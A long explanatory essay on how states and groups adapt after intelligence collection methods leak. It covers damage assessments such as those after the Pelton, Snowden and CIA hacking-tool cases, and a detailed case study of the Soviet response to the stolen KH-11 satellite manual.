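# How fast watched states and groups adapt when a surveillance method leaks

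## What does the watched side learn when a collection method leaks?

Intelligence services gather information that other states and groups want to keep secret. A collection method is any technical or human way of doing this, such as a satellite camera or a paid informer. Most methods yield more while the watched state or group (the target) does not understand them, so the service keeps its methods secret too. A compromise occurs when the target, or someone who may inform it, learns of a method. A countermeasure is any change the target then makes to reduce the method's yield.

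Some surveillance methods stopped yielding intelligence within weeks of being exposed, while others kept working for years. Part of the difference lies in exactly what the target learned. Anyone who wants to check compliance with a treaty or a limit on AI computing faces the same problem if the inspected party will eventually understand the methods used.

### Four methods and what defeats them

Anyone who tracks a photographic satellite can predict its orbit, and a target that knows when it will pass over can keep things indoors until it has gone. If the target also knows how small an object the camera can resolve, it knows what it can safely leave outside. The first American photographic satellites dropped their exposed film back to earth in capsules. CORONA, a CIA programme, had its first success in August 1960, and according to Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance,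 1958-1976*, that one-day mission brought back more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane flights. Later satellites send their pictures down by radio through relay satellites, so analysts get them almost at once.

A signals satellite carries antennas and receivers instead of a camera. The American GRAB satellite began intercepting Soviet radar emissions in 1960. *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) recounts that by 1976 satellites in higher orbits could also intercept communications and missile telemetry, the measurements such as fuel flow and acceleration that a missile radios to the ground during a test. It is valuable for the target to learn which transmissions the satellite can pick up, because it can then encrypt those links, lower their power or send the messages another way.

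A cable tap copies traffic from a wire or an optical fibre, on land or on the seabed. On an old copper cable, a device clamped around the cable can pick up the signal by induction without cutting anything. On fibre, the tapper has to divert a little of the light. Unless the device can transmit its recordings, someone must return to collect them. The most useful thing for the target to learn is the tap's location. A target that knows only that a tap exists must search a whole network or encrypt everything on it, but one that knows the location can send a ship there.

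A software exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed, such as copying files to an outsider. Most people assume that states have exploits, but to protect itself a target needs to know which flaw an exploit uses. Once the flaw is known, the program's maker can write a patch, a correction that closes the flaw on every machine whose owner installs it.

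### The layers of a secret

"The method leaked" can mean several different things. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, drew fine distinctions between them in its rules for its own staff. Under its *IMINT Program Classification Guide* (2005), many general facts about what imaging satellites do were open, but the specifics of how they do it, and how successfully, were "invariably classified". For example, the need for relay satellites was public, but the identity of the particular relay was secret. The office's *SIGINT Program Classification Guide* (2005), which covers signals satellites, has separate headings for existence, capabilities, targeting, engineering design, operations and vulnerability, and lists 18 reasons why a disclosure would do harm.

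For most purposes, what the watched side learns from a leak can be divided into four layers: that a method exists, what it can do, when and where the watcher uses it, and how it works internally. For example, an army that wants to hide a new mobile missile launcher from a photographic satellite might learn any of these things about the satellite.

- If the army knows only that such satellites exist, it has to keep the launcher under a roof nearly all the time, and the crew gets little practice.
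- Once it learns that the camera cannot see through cloud, or cannot tell plywood from steel, it can train on overcast days and park plywood launchers in the open.
- With the timetable of passes, it can train in any weather and roll the launcher indoors before each pass.
- If it learns how the satellite receives its commands, it can try to interfere with them and leave the launcher where it is.

A determined target that knows only that a method exists can often evade it, but has to take blanket precautions that get in the way of its own work. Each further detail it learns makes the countermeasure less burdensome or more precise.

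Launch schedules, as well as orbits, can reveal when a target will be watched. The National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO Launch IPG* (2004), a guide to protecting information about launches, lists schedules that reveal "replenishment needs" among the things to guard. A target that hears of a delayed launch or a broken satellite may learn that it will go unwatched for some months.

The layers also overlap. The National Reconnaissance Office warned its staff that two harmless statements may reveal a secret when combined. A US intelligence official likewise told a congressional committee that foreign services assemble a mosaic from many sources and that successive disclosures have a cumulative effect. The testimony was published as the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Knowledge of US Intelligence and Its D&D Implications* (1998). A target may therefore have worked out half of a method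 years before the leak that makes the news.

### How a method comes out

A spy who sells a collection method informs only the buyer. The watcher usually doesn't find out until it catches the spy, which can take years. This is the most dangerous situation for the watcher, because the buyer can plant false information in a channel the watcher still trusts. The buyer also has a reason to hold back, since a sudden countermeasure may point to the spy.

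Government employees usually supply the secret material in press reports, according to a reference article from Salem Press. The watcher reads the report on the same day as the target, so it knows that a compromise has happened, but it cannot be sure that anyone on the other side noticed or believed it. Such reports are also unreliable. Richelson records that when *Aviation Week* wrote about American reconnaissance satellites in June 1958, a CIA official compared the article with the real CORONA programme and found a few facts mixed with a good deal of speculation and deduction.

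It is disputed whether publication or espionage does more harm. US Justice Department lawyers prosecuting Daniel Hale, an accused leaker, argued that publication may amplify the damage because "every country gains access", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Lab's Future Is At Risk, Report Warns*. But they were arguing for a prosecution, and they considered only how many countries gain access. A spy may give a single customer a full technical manual, and the watcher will not know that anything is wrong.

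In a mass disclosure, an insider or an intruder takes thousands of internal documents, which reach the public directly or through journalists. Readers get several layers of information at once, in the watcher's own words, and have less reason to doubt them than a newspaper's paraphrase. The watcher knows it has lost files but may need months to establish which ones. One exposure can also prompt another. After Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, promised "further declassification", as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *DNI Clapper*.

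Finally, a government may reveal its own method. Everyone then learns of it and knows that everyone else has too, but the government chooses what to reveal and when. President Jimmy Carter did this on 1 October 1978, when he acknowledged that the United States operated photographic satellites. His administration wanted to convince the public that it could detect Soviet cheating on a new arms treaty, SALT II. President Kennedy had imposed secrecy partly because he feared that an open admission would tempt Moscow to interfere with the satellites. Richelson writes that the State Department later found that the bad consequences some officials had feared did not occur. This is weak evidence for openness in general, because Carter revealed only that the satellites existed, which a defence secretary had described as widely known six years earlier. The government did not admit until June 1987 that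 its satellites could deliver pictures in near real time, long after a former CIA employee had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, the satellite that did so.

Official disclosure can also mislead. In a May 1967 memo, a writer who Richelson says was probably a CIA official suggested that the United States admit to having satellite photographs with a ground resolution of 3 to 10 feet, while implying that it needed nothing sharper. The admission would have been true of the older cameras and would have helped to hide better ones.

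### What the target can do about it

Two possible responses are denial and deception. As intelligence professionals define them, denial means stopping the watcher from seeing or hearing something, and deception means leading the watcher to believe something false. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) lists the usual forms of denial. Encryption, landlines and couriers are used against signals collection, while camouflage, underground facilities and work timed between satellite passes are used against imagery. Bruce spent half of a 24-year intelligence career on the subject and argues for more spending on it, which may bias his estimates of how common and effective these practices are.

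His best example of deception is from Libya. In March 1990 a newly trained analyst found that the Libyans had staged a fire at their chemical weapons plant at Rabta. US intelligence had already reported the fire as real. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres for smoke and sent ambulances to the scene, while the plant went on working. They probably didn't need a stolen manual for this, only the knowledge that somebody was watching from above and a rough idea of what a burnt factory looks like from there.

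Four other responses are open to some targets, depending on the method:

- Removal takes away the device itself, such as a tap or a hidden microphone. It ends the collection at that spot and tells the watcher so.
- Jamming drowns a receiver or a command link in noise. It works only while the jammer transmits, and the watcher usually notices.
- Patching closes the flaw that an exploit needs. The software's maker writes the patch, but each owner has to install it, so protection spreads unevenly.
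- Deliberate inaction leaves everything as it was. The target may want to protect the spy who told it, keep a channel open for deception, or avoid a cost larger than the loss.

If a surveillance method keeps producing intelligence after it leaks, the watcher cannot tell from that intelligence alone whether the target is unaware of the method, knows about it but has chosen not to react, or has begun to choose what the watcher collects.

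### Adaptation lag

Adaptation lag is the time from a compromise to the first recorded countermeasure. Dividing it into four stages is useful because the delay can arise in any of them.

The target first has to learn about the method, which means the information must reach the people who can use it. A secret service that has bought a satellite's manual may be slow to share it with the engineers whose missiles the satellite photographs. The target then has to believe what it has learned, and it has reason to be wary because watchers do plant falsehoods. In October 1960, Richelson notes, American officials discussed reporting invented failures of SAMOS, an Air Force satellite programme, to mislead both the Soviet Union and their own public. Next, the target decides whether to respond by weighing the value of the secret against the money, the inconvenience and the risk to its source. The last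 step, deployment, varies most in how long it takes. An order to move launchers indoors can take effect the same day, while new encryption for a missile's radio may have to wait for the next design.

The measured lag can be too long if the watcher notices a countermeasure late, or too short if a spy began selling secrets earlier than investigators believe. A successful deception may never enter the record. The first countermeasure seldom ends a method's usefulness, so the watcher may keep collecting for years even when the lag is short.

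### Whether the leak caused the change

A countermeasure that follows a leak may have another cause. Targets also modernise their equipment, tighten security after their own scandals, and learn from other sources. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, drew up a list of damaging press disclosures for a committee. The list appears in The Intercept's *Pages From Denial and Deception Except Redacted* (2017). One entry concerned a letter to a newspaper about Israel's 1967 attack on an American ship. The agency wrote that the target had not changed its behaviour but planned to upgrade to fibre and cable, and that the NSA could not confirm whether the letter was the reason. Organisations worldwide were moving to fibre in those years for speed and capacity.

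The same list is incomplete. The NSA told the committee that it had not discussed every disclosure that led to no change, so nobody can use the list to work out how often leaks provoke a response.

Sometimes what looks like a response to surveillance began before the surveillance did. According to Bruce, the Soviet Union disguised two deep command bunkers near Moscow as research facilities, and American analysts needed ten years of satellite imagery to see through the disguise. The disguise may well have been a reaction to overhead photography, but the building of such bunkers was not a reaction to satellites, because it began in the late 1940s, more than a decade before CORONA returned its first film. In other cases, a response has several possible causes. Within a few years, Moscow obtained secrets about American satellites from several spies, whose cases three US agencies examined together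 in a joint study in 1982–83. A Soviet countermeasure from that period could have been a response to information from any of them.

To show cause, an investigator has to estimate what the target would have done without the leak. One way is to compare the exposed channel with a similar channel that the leak did not touch:

effect of the leak = (change on the exposed channel) − (change on the unexposed channel)

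Suppose, as an invented example, that a target encrypted 20 per cent of its traffic on each of two channels before a leak exposed one of them. A year later, it encrypted 60 per cent on the exposed channel and 50 per cent on the other. Encryption on the exposed channel rose by 40 points, but the comparison attributes only 10 of those to the leak, because encryption on the other channel rose by 30. This assumes that the two channels would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it understates the effect if the leak frightened the target into encrypting everything. A second target that used the same equipment but never learned of the method could also serve as the comparison, though no such target may exist if the leak was a press report read worldwide.

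Historians of intelligence rarely have figures of this kind. The watcher also sees less of the target as countermeasures take effect, so the measurements are poorest when they matter most. The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial. A countermeasure that fits a detail found only in the leaked material is much better evidence than a general tightening of security, and a break from a long steady trend is better evidence than its continuation. An order from the target's own archives that cites the leak would come closest to proving that the leak caused the change.

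## How do governments estimate the damage from a compromised method, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

A government that discovers a compromise usually orders a damage assessment, an official study of what the compromise revealed and the damage it did. Politicians and prosecutors often cite these studies as proof that leaks do harm. The few that have become public are fairly informative about what leaked, but contain very little on whether the target changed its behavior in response.

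### From stolen files to lost intelligence

A full assessment would go through five steps:

1. Assessors establish what got out, using computer logs, a spy's confession or the published documents themselves.
2. They work out what the adversary received and understood. A stolen file may never reach a foreign service, and a service that gets it may have nobody who can follow it.
3. They look for changes in the adversary's behaviour, such as new encryption, and try to rule out other causes.
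4. They estimate the intelligence lost, meaning what the method would have gone on producing if the adversary had not changed.
5. They work out the cost of a replacement, including the years during which nobody is watching.

Information is exposed once an outsider could have obtained it. To show that the adversary acted on it, assessors have to get as far as the third step. The numbers can shrink a great deal on the way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thief copies 10,000 files, that half of them reach a foreign service, that its analysts understand a fifth of those, and that they act on a tenth of what they understand:

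10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100 files acted on

An assessor who stopped at the first step would report 10,000 compromised files. Even the smaller number could be a poor measure of the damage, because leaking one satellite manual may do more harm than leaking thousands of routine memos.

### Who conducts one in the United States

The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 732, dated 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published the text as *Damage Assessments*. Agencies must assess the damage whenever they know or suspect that classified intelligence has reached someone unauthorised and that this may damage national security. If the material came from one agency and affects nobody else, that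 agency's head conducts the assessment. Otherwise the agencies conduct it jointly, and the director of national intelligence can appoint the national counterintelligence executive to lead.

That post no longer exists under that name. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center took over its duties in law in 2017, according to the centre's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) in the Federal Register. In 2025, ODNI was considering whether to shrink or close the centre, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). The centre still had a deputy director in May 2026, when he took on election security work, according to Defense One's *ODNI assigns two to coordinate spy agencies on election security* (2026).

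The directive lists ten things that every assessment must contain, half of which concern security weaknesses and the prevention of further harm. Under the item on impact, assessors must consider how highly classified the material was, how much of it was exposed and for how long, how many organisations had a stake in it, and the lifespan of the systems involved. None of these factors concerns what the adversary did next. Assessors must also estimate "actual or potential damage", so they can report serious damage without finding any change in the adversary's behaviour. No item deals separately with the cost of replacement.

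Two other rules affect the result. An assessment may not unduly interfere with a criminal investigation, so assessors can go months without access to a suspect. All affected agencies also review the draft for factual accuracy. These agencies know the material best, but they may be held responsible for the loss.

The directive covers only classified intelligence. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, says US officials acknowledged in November 2026 that intruders had entered a CIA and ODNI system for analysing public information. The officials said no classified material was at risk. The directive would not require a damage assessment for such an intrusion alone.

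### The debriefing of Ronald Pelton

Ronald Pelton had worked in the NSA office that attacked Soviet cipher systems and had written its manual on them. He resigned in 1979, bankrupt, and in 1980 began selling the KGB what he remembered. The FBI arrested him in November 1985, and a jury convicted him the next year. Because he had sold no documents, officials assessing the damage had no missing files to count.

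The two sides agreed to delay sentencing so that the government could question Pelton first. The questioning lasted from July to December 1986, and the hope of a lighter sentence gave him a reason to cooperate. His questioners had to rely entirely on his memory, and at one point they tried a technique close to hypnosis. Pelton lied at first, but he eventually gave a fuller account after they confronted him with a polygraph result that indicated deception. The judge still imposed the maximum sentence, three consecutive life terms plus ten years.

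The NSA learned things it would never have thought to ask about, including that Pelton had tried to sell his information to the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson before he went to the Soviets. Anderson published it without paying him. An assessor who dated the compromise of that material from Pelton's first contact with the KGB would have been wrong about both when and how it leaked.

The case also shows why the second step, estimating what the adversary understood, needs evidence beyond a list of what Pelton knew, which would have been the same in 1980 and 1983. In Vienna in 1980, KGB officers questioned him for about 44 hours, but they had no expertise in codes and got less from him than they might have. In 1983 a far better interrogator drew out nearly everything he knew about his job.

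Even if Pelton was truthful, he could only report what he remembered telling the KGB three to six years earlier. During his FBI interrogation in 1985, he marked the position of a secret undersea cable tap on a map, and the mark was off by a considerable distance. We cannot tell from the map alone whether he gave the KGB a better position in 1980. He also could not tell his questioners what Moscow had done about the tap.

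### Where the errors come from

An agency deciding whether to replace a cipher should assume that the adversary has read and understood everything it might have obtained, because underestimating what the adversary knows could be disastrous. But officials go wrong when they present a figure based on that assumption as a measurement of harm.

Lost intelligence is also hard to measure, since nobody has a record of the messages they failed to intercept. Assessors can compare the yield before and after a leak, but a fall may only mean that the target had less to say. The method might also have stopped working soon even without the leak. If a target was going to replace its radios in two years anyway, and the leak made it replace them at once, only two years of intelligence were lost.

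Some forecasts of damage have rested on no evidence about the adversary. In 1961 a State Department official proposed showing Soviet officials a picture from the CORONA satellite. A CIA security chief replied that this would do "grievous damage" to collection. As Richelson points out, the chief's only support was a list of the extensive measures the government had taken to keep the programme secret, which makes the argument circular.

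Prosecutors need to show serious harm to justify a heavy sentence, and an agency can cite the same harm to argue for money or stricter rules. In Pelton's case the NSA's director, General William Odom, told the court before the trial that the disclosures amounted to a virtual tutorial for Moscow on American signals intelligence. He may well have been right, since the NSA knew what Pelton had worked on, but he said this before the six-month debriefing had begun.

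Officials who want to disclose something have the opposite incentive. In July 1974 the intelligence agencies met to discuss whether to admit that American reconnaissance satellites existed, according to a record kept by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 1974). The director of central intelligence, William Colby, opened the meeting by saying he wanted to admit it. The admiral who spoke for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the armed services thought an admission would do no damage, and looked forward to using selected photographs to prove points about Soviet forces. General Lew Allen of the NSA argued against it, because questions about camera satellites would lead to questions about signals satellites. Each man's forecast suited the work of his own agency, although they were all judging the same programme after the same years of press reports.

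### Press exposures of the National Reconnaissance Office

The NRO's existence was an official secret until 1992, so each mention in a newspaper counted as a breach. On 7 January 1974 the chief of the CIA's Special Security Center sent a history of these breaches to a group studying the NRO's security. According to Richelson (2008), in *Out of the Black*, he summarised eight press references, starting with a *New York Times* article of January 1971. Heavy deletions in the first public copy apparently removed all comment on whether the articles were accurate. The Black Vault (2020), a website that collects declassified documents, asked for a new review in 2019 and received the full text except for one name, more than 45 years after the history was sent.

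On 9 December 1973 the *Washington Post* published the first major article on the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). Officials at the time checked it claim by claim in the NRO's *Analysis of "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky"*. They accepted much of it but disputed other points, such as the claim that the satellite programmes routinely ran far over budget. The article said that only "a relative handful" of specialists knew of the office's activities, but officials noted that 86,000 people had access to at least part of the secret. The analysis's 24 numbered entries assess the article's accuracy, and none reports a Soviet reaction.

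The NRO's security review of June 1974 recalled that secrecy had begun partly from fear that disclosures would prompt Soviet countermeasures. It counted about seven press references up to mid-1973. Officials had ignored them, and the reviewers thought the lack of follow-up might show that this was the right policy. A later NRO chronology (1977) notes that "no inquiries were received" after the *Post* story. Both documents focus on whether journalists followed up, which is poor evidence of what the Soviet military was doing. The office's staff still recommended continued secrecy in 1977, arguing that admitting the name would expose further details and make the office an easier target for Soviet spies.

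The word "breach" also covered violations of secrecy rules that involved no leak to the public, so a total of breaches includes these too. In the NRO's *Security Breach* (1974), for example, the office's staff complained about an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, a classified journal for intelligence officers, because it mentioned the NRO and signals satellites at too low a classification level.

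These papers give no sign that the United States lost any intelligence because of the exposures. But the exposures are a weak test of whether leaks do damage, because the newspapers revealed little more than an office's name, its place in the Air Force and a rough budget, which would have done very little to help a Soviet commander hide a missile.

### The Snowden files and the CIA's hacking tools

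Newspapers published the first stories from Edward Snowden's NSA files on 6 June 2013. On 11 July the Defense Intelligence Agency set up a task force to find and assess the defence material among them. The task force's initial report, completed that December, was 39 pages long. The agency released 12 pages, which described the damage as "grave", but withheld the entire assessment of impact, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak staggering, lacks specifics*. The task force also dealt with defence material other than the NSA's own, so its conclusion is not a specific assessment of the damage to the interception methods reported in the news.

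*Why Can’t Jason Leopold Have the Information Mike Rogers Already Leaked*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, argues that the report appears to count a file as compromised once Snowden's software had accessed it, and to discuss damage that might follow if the file came out. This reading is uncertain because so much of the report is missing. If it is correct, "grave" described the possible consequences of exposure, and the task force had not found that anyone had acted on the files. The government answered another request with 140 pages of assessments and related papers, all fully blacked out, as reported in Techdirt's *Here's 140 Fully-Redacted Pages Explaining How Much Snowden's Leaks Have Harmed*.

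Politicians were already using the secret report by then. Mike Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, who led the House Intelligence Committee, said they were citing it to "counter the narrative that Snowden is a heroic whistleblower", and they had the administration's approval, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA Lawsuit No. 5*. They gave no examples of damage, because the report was classified. Documents released later showed that officials had given members of Congress talking points, which then reached the press, according to emptywheel's *Congressional Priorities for Defense Intelligence Agency* (2015). The public therefore heard only the findings that suited one side, though this doesn't show that the assessors exaggerated.

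The CIA was more candid about what it did not know when it studied its own loss. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began to release material on the agency's hacking tools. A CIA task force reported on the theft that October, and Senator Ron Wyden published parts of its report in 2020. The task force estimated that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower because the network lacked adequate records of what its users did. The CIA noticed the theft about a year after it happened, and the task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet. The published parts of the report deal mostly with lax security. They are good evidence that the tools were exposed, but they don't establish whether others reused them.

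Assessors can sometimes set an upper bound on the damage. Julian Assange of WikiLeaks had threatened to release an encrypted "insurance file" said to hold more US documents. According to Leopold in *Secret Government Report*, the task force that reviewed the disclosures by Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, concluded that the file probably contained only material it had already examined.

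### The case for keeping the proof secret

Agencies reply to their critics that proving damage would reveal methods, and the argument has some force. To prove that a target abandoned a radio link because of a leak, an agency would have to admit that it had been reading the link and say when it lost access. Everyone else who used the same equipment would then learn that it was unsafe.

Pelton's trial shows that prosecuting a leak can force a government to reveal secrets. To convict him, the government had to admit for the first time that American signals intelligence targeted the Soviet Union, and to show the jury the map on which Pelton had marked the cable tap. It chose to reveal that one operation and protect the rest, including the NSA's work on Soviet ciphers, so the press took Pelton for a minor functionary. Secrecy led the public to underestimate the damage in his case, whereas critics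 of the Snowden assessments suspect that it led the public to overestimate the damage from Snowden's leaks.

Agencies can share some findings more widely without revealing a method. Ruppersberger told his committee in February 2014 that other members of Congress could learn the full extent of the Snowden compromises from the DIA's report "without compromising sources and methods". North-Best quoted him in *IRTF 2*, a public records request, to argue that the government should release the report, but he was speaking of members of Congress, not the public. Members who read it could check whether the evidence supports the word "grave", though they would depend on the same agencies for the facts. A writer on the legal blog Lawfare commented that outsiders can hardly make a fair assessment of the harm Snowden did, and that insiders may find it difficult too, for the opposite reasons. No American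 agency appears to have published a damage assessment of a collection method in 2025 or 2026.

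## Did the Soviet Union hide more after it bought the KH-11 satellite manual?

It probably did, at least with mobile weapons. American officials reported new concealment within nine months of the sale. But Soviet concealment had already been growing for about ten years, and no published figures separate the manual's effect from that trend.

### A camera satellite that dropped no film

The KH-11, code-named KENNEN, went into orbit in December 1976. It sent its pictures down by radio, while film from earlier satellites had taken days or weeks to reach analysts. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* recounts that on 21 January 1977, the day after President Carter was sworn in, the acting head of the CIA showed him satellite photographs of his inauguration.

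Soviet trackers could follow the new KH-11 satellite, but apparently they did not know what it carried. The main account is Wilson (1978), *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed officials. The officials said the Soviet Union had "misclassified" the KH-11 as non-photographic and so, for more than a year, had not tried to hide weapons from it. They did not explain the mistake, but the satellite's unusual behaviour may have caused it. The KH-11 dropped no film capsules and flew about 150 miles higher than HEXAGON, the film satellite that then photographed most of the Soviet Union.

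The journalist Covault heard much the same story before the spy case. In *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One...*, he recalls that he had worked out the satellite's purpose by early 1977, and that General David Jones, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked him not to publish. Jones told him that, according to intercepted conversations, the Soviets thought the KH-11 was an advanced weather satellite and were leaving missile silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered as it passed. The account is weaker evidence because Jones was trying to stop a story and Covault wrote it down decades later. A naval journal, U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980), pointed out that nobody outside the two countries' intelligence services could judge the claim.

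A formerly secret study, which the US government released in June 2025, makes it more plausible that the Soviet Union hid more after buying the manual. William Harris and Robert Perry of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote it for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency wanted to know whether satellites would give warning of a "breakout", a Soviet deployment of weapons large enough to upset the strategic balance. Perry's 1976 draft, *Breakout Part II*, describes how the Americans exchanged the orbits of two older satellites. HEXAGON photographed wide areas, while GAMBIT took sharper pictures of small ones, and each had a recognisable orbit. The first exchange apparently confused Soviet trackers. A GAMBIT flying in HEXAGON's usual orbit then photographed equipment that the Soviets had previously concealed. The equipment was visible because the trackers had misidentified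 the satellite, not because its camera had improved.

The trick soon stopped working. From 1975 Soviet trackers could readily tell HEXAGON from GAMBIT, and crews left some items in view of HEXAGON but hid them from GAMBIT. The Soviets had adapted even faster to the first HEXAGON. Harris writes in *Breakout Part I* that by 1971 the Soviet Union had a nationwide system for limiting radio emissions and hiding activity from satellites, which the Americans called OMEGA. An NSA official told him that the Soviets added HEXAGON's mission and the width of the strip it photographed to OMEGA right after the first launch. Intercepted chatter suggested they had known in advance. If the KH-11 did go unrecognised for over a year, that was an unusual success.

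### The sale in Athens

Harris had expected spies to give away satellite secrets. He wrote that about one American worker in a thousand had clearance for satellite and signals intelligence, so Soviet agents had probably already reached some of them.

William Kampiles joined the CIA in March 1977 as a watch officer, monitoring incoming reports, and resigned that November. Copy 155 of the *KH-11 System Technical Manual* was in a file near his work station. According to the appeal judgment in *United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), a jury convicted him of giving a Soviet officer the manual's contents page and first section in Athens on 23 February 1978, and delivering the other seven sections on 2 March. He received $3,000 for the manual.

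The CIA learned of the meetings from Kampiles himself, who hoped to become a double agent. That spring or early summer he wrote to a CIA acquaintance about his contacts with the Soviet officer but did not mention the manual. Under questioning on 15 August, he confessed to selling it, and a search of the watch office then failed to find Copy 155. The Soviet Union had the manual for more than five months before the CIA found out.

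The copy Kampiles sold in Athens may not have been the first to go missing. According to *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage*, a news report on the verdict, there were 350 copies. Kampiles's lawyer said he had been told that 17 were missing. Nobody has shown that any of those reached Moscow, but the date of the Athens sale marks only the first compromise that investigators could prove.

Sources disagree about which Soviet intelligence service bought the manual. Lardner (1985), in *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say*, names the KGB. The appeal judgment identifies the buyer as Michael Zavali, the military attaché at the Soviet embassy. Military attachés normally worked for the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, and Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer writing for ClearanceJobs, says Zavali was a GRU officer. The buyer was almost certainly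 the GRU. It answered to the General Staff, which also directed the forces that had missiles and aircraft to hide, so the information had a fairly short route to those forces, though not necessarily a quick one. In August 1978, when Covault told White House officials that his magazine would now publish, Admiral Daniel Murphy objected that the manual might not yet have circulated widely in the Soviet military.

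### How to hide by timetable

The trackers did not need a manual to know when the KH-11 would pass, because a satellite's height fixes the time it takes to circle the earth:

T = 2π√(a³/μ)

Here T is the orbital period, a is the distance from the centre of the earth, and μ is a constant for the earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². Perry lists HEXAGON's altitude as 82 to 144 nautical miles. A satellite 150 miles above the middle of that range would be about 450 kilometres up. In a circular orbit at that height, a would be 6,371 + 450 = 6,821 kilometres and T would be about 5,600 seconds, or 93 minutes, so the satellite would circle the earth 15.4 times a day.

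Most of those orbits miss any given site, because the earth turns underneath. At Moscow's latitude, successive tracks of a near-polar orbit lie about 1,500 kilometres apart. The KH-11 could photograph to the side, and a CIA official later disclosed that it had taken some pictures from as far as 504 miles (811 kilometres) away. From a height of 450 kilometres, that range covers about 650 kilometres on each side of the track, or a strip 1,300 kilometres wide. A site falls inside the strip in daylight on nearly nine days out of ten, and about as often at night, when an ordinary camera records little. The satellite covers about 7.1 kilometres of ground per second, so even when it passes directly overhead, the site is within range for only about three minutes.

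A missile crew that kept its launcher in a shed from ten minutes before a satellite's three-minute daylight pass until ten minutes after it would hide the launcher for 23 minutes, less than 2 per cent of the day. If the crew knew that one of ten satellites carried a camera but not which one, and all ten passed at different times, it would have to hide the launcher for 230 minutes, nearly four hours. The manual helped such a crew by adding one more satellite to the list of those to hide from and sparing the crew from guessing about the others.

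A satellite can upset the timetable by firing its engine. Covault had heard that the KH-11 carried a lot of propellant for changing its track over the ground. After each change, the trackers must measure the new orbit and warn every site before the next pass. Even so, both sides routinely hid from satellites. Wilson notes that when the CIA's ship *Glomar Explorer* set out to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the ocean floor, the crew waited until Soviet satellites were out of range before lowering a steel cable through the ship's hull.

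### What the officials saw in 1978

Wilson's sources said that, since obtaining the manual, the Soviets had been moving some weapons out of range of the KH-11's cameras when the satellite passed over certain points. Many intelligence specialists believed this was a direct result of the sale, but officials stressed that they could not be sure the sale was the only reason. Kampiles delivered the last sections on 2 March and the officials spoke on 22 November, so the change came within nine months. It may have come much sooner, since the officials did not say when they first noticed it.

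The timing of the concealment is the best evidence that the manual caused it. According to the officials, the Soviets had ignored the KH-11 for a year, then began hiding things as it passed over. If they had been tightening security generally, they would have hidden weapons from every satellite.

But the Soviets could have identified the satellite without the manual. Covault and a colleague had done so using tips and a pocket calculator, and Soviet analysts had radars and telescopes. Kampiles's arrest in August also put the case in the newspapers, and *Aviation Week* ran its first article on the KH-11 on 28 August. Some of what the officials saw that autumn may have been a response to the publicity.

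An earlier trend also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the sale. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, wrote that Soviet concealment and deception had increased after 1968 and become still more widespread after 1972. He finished his part of the study three months before the sale. If the growth continued, American analysts would have found more concealment in 1978 even if Kampiles had not sold the manual.

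It is unclear how fast Soviet concealment was actually growing, because the Americans had only recently begun to look for it. Harris traced the first sustained effort to collect data on Soviet deception to an NSA group in 1970–71. The national centre for interpreting satellite photographs assigned one person to the subject in 1973. Part of the increase may have come from analysts searching harder. Harris also quotes Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist, who called it a tautology that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden.

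A fairly simple comparison between satellites might have settled whether the manual was the cause. If it was, concealment should have risen during KH-11 passes after March 1978 but followed its earlier trend during HEXAGON passes. The United States had pictures from both satellites, but no such comparison has become public.

In his October 1976 draft, Perry expected Soviet designers to have a good grasp of the best American performance within five or six years, just by improving their own satellites. If he was right, the manual gave them that knowledge about four years early. The gain could have been larger, since he also thought the Soviets might be ten years behind in the electronics that a satellite like the KH-11 required.

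RAND analysts worried about attacks on satellites as well as concealment. Perry feared that the Soviets might jam or quietly damage a KH-11 and deploy new missiles before the Americans could replace it. Harris thought the Soviets would have little reason to take such risks in peacetime while concealment was enough. The 1978 reports fit Harris's expectation better, because they describe weapons moved out of view and mention no interference with the satellite.

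### Mobile weapons and fixed ones

The Soviet Union could move some weapons before each pass, but not intercontinental missiles in silos or submarines in port or under construction. Wilson gives two examples of weapons that could be moved, the SS-20, a medium-range missile on a mobile launcher, and the Backfire bomber. Before the sale, Perry already thought that a KH-11 that worked as planned would probably be enough to check the status of silos and submarine yards. He was much less confident about mobile missiles, because a crew could plan around the passes, work in the dark and use the cloud that on average covered 60 per cent of the Soviet Union.

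American officials disagreed about how much damage the sale had done. Intelligence professionals called it a "disaster" because the Soviet Union now understood a prime source of information. Carter administration officials called it a major breach of security but said they could still monitor arms control agreements. The administration had a motive to say it could still monitor them, because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II.

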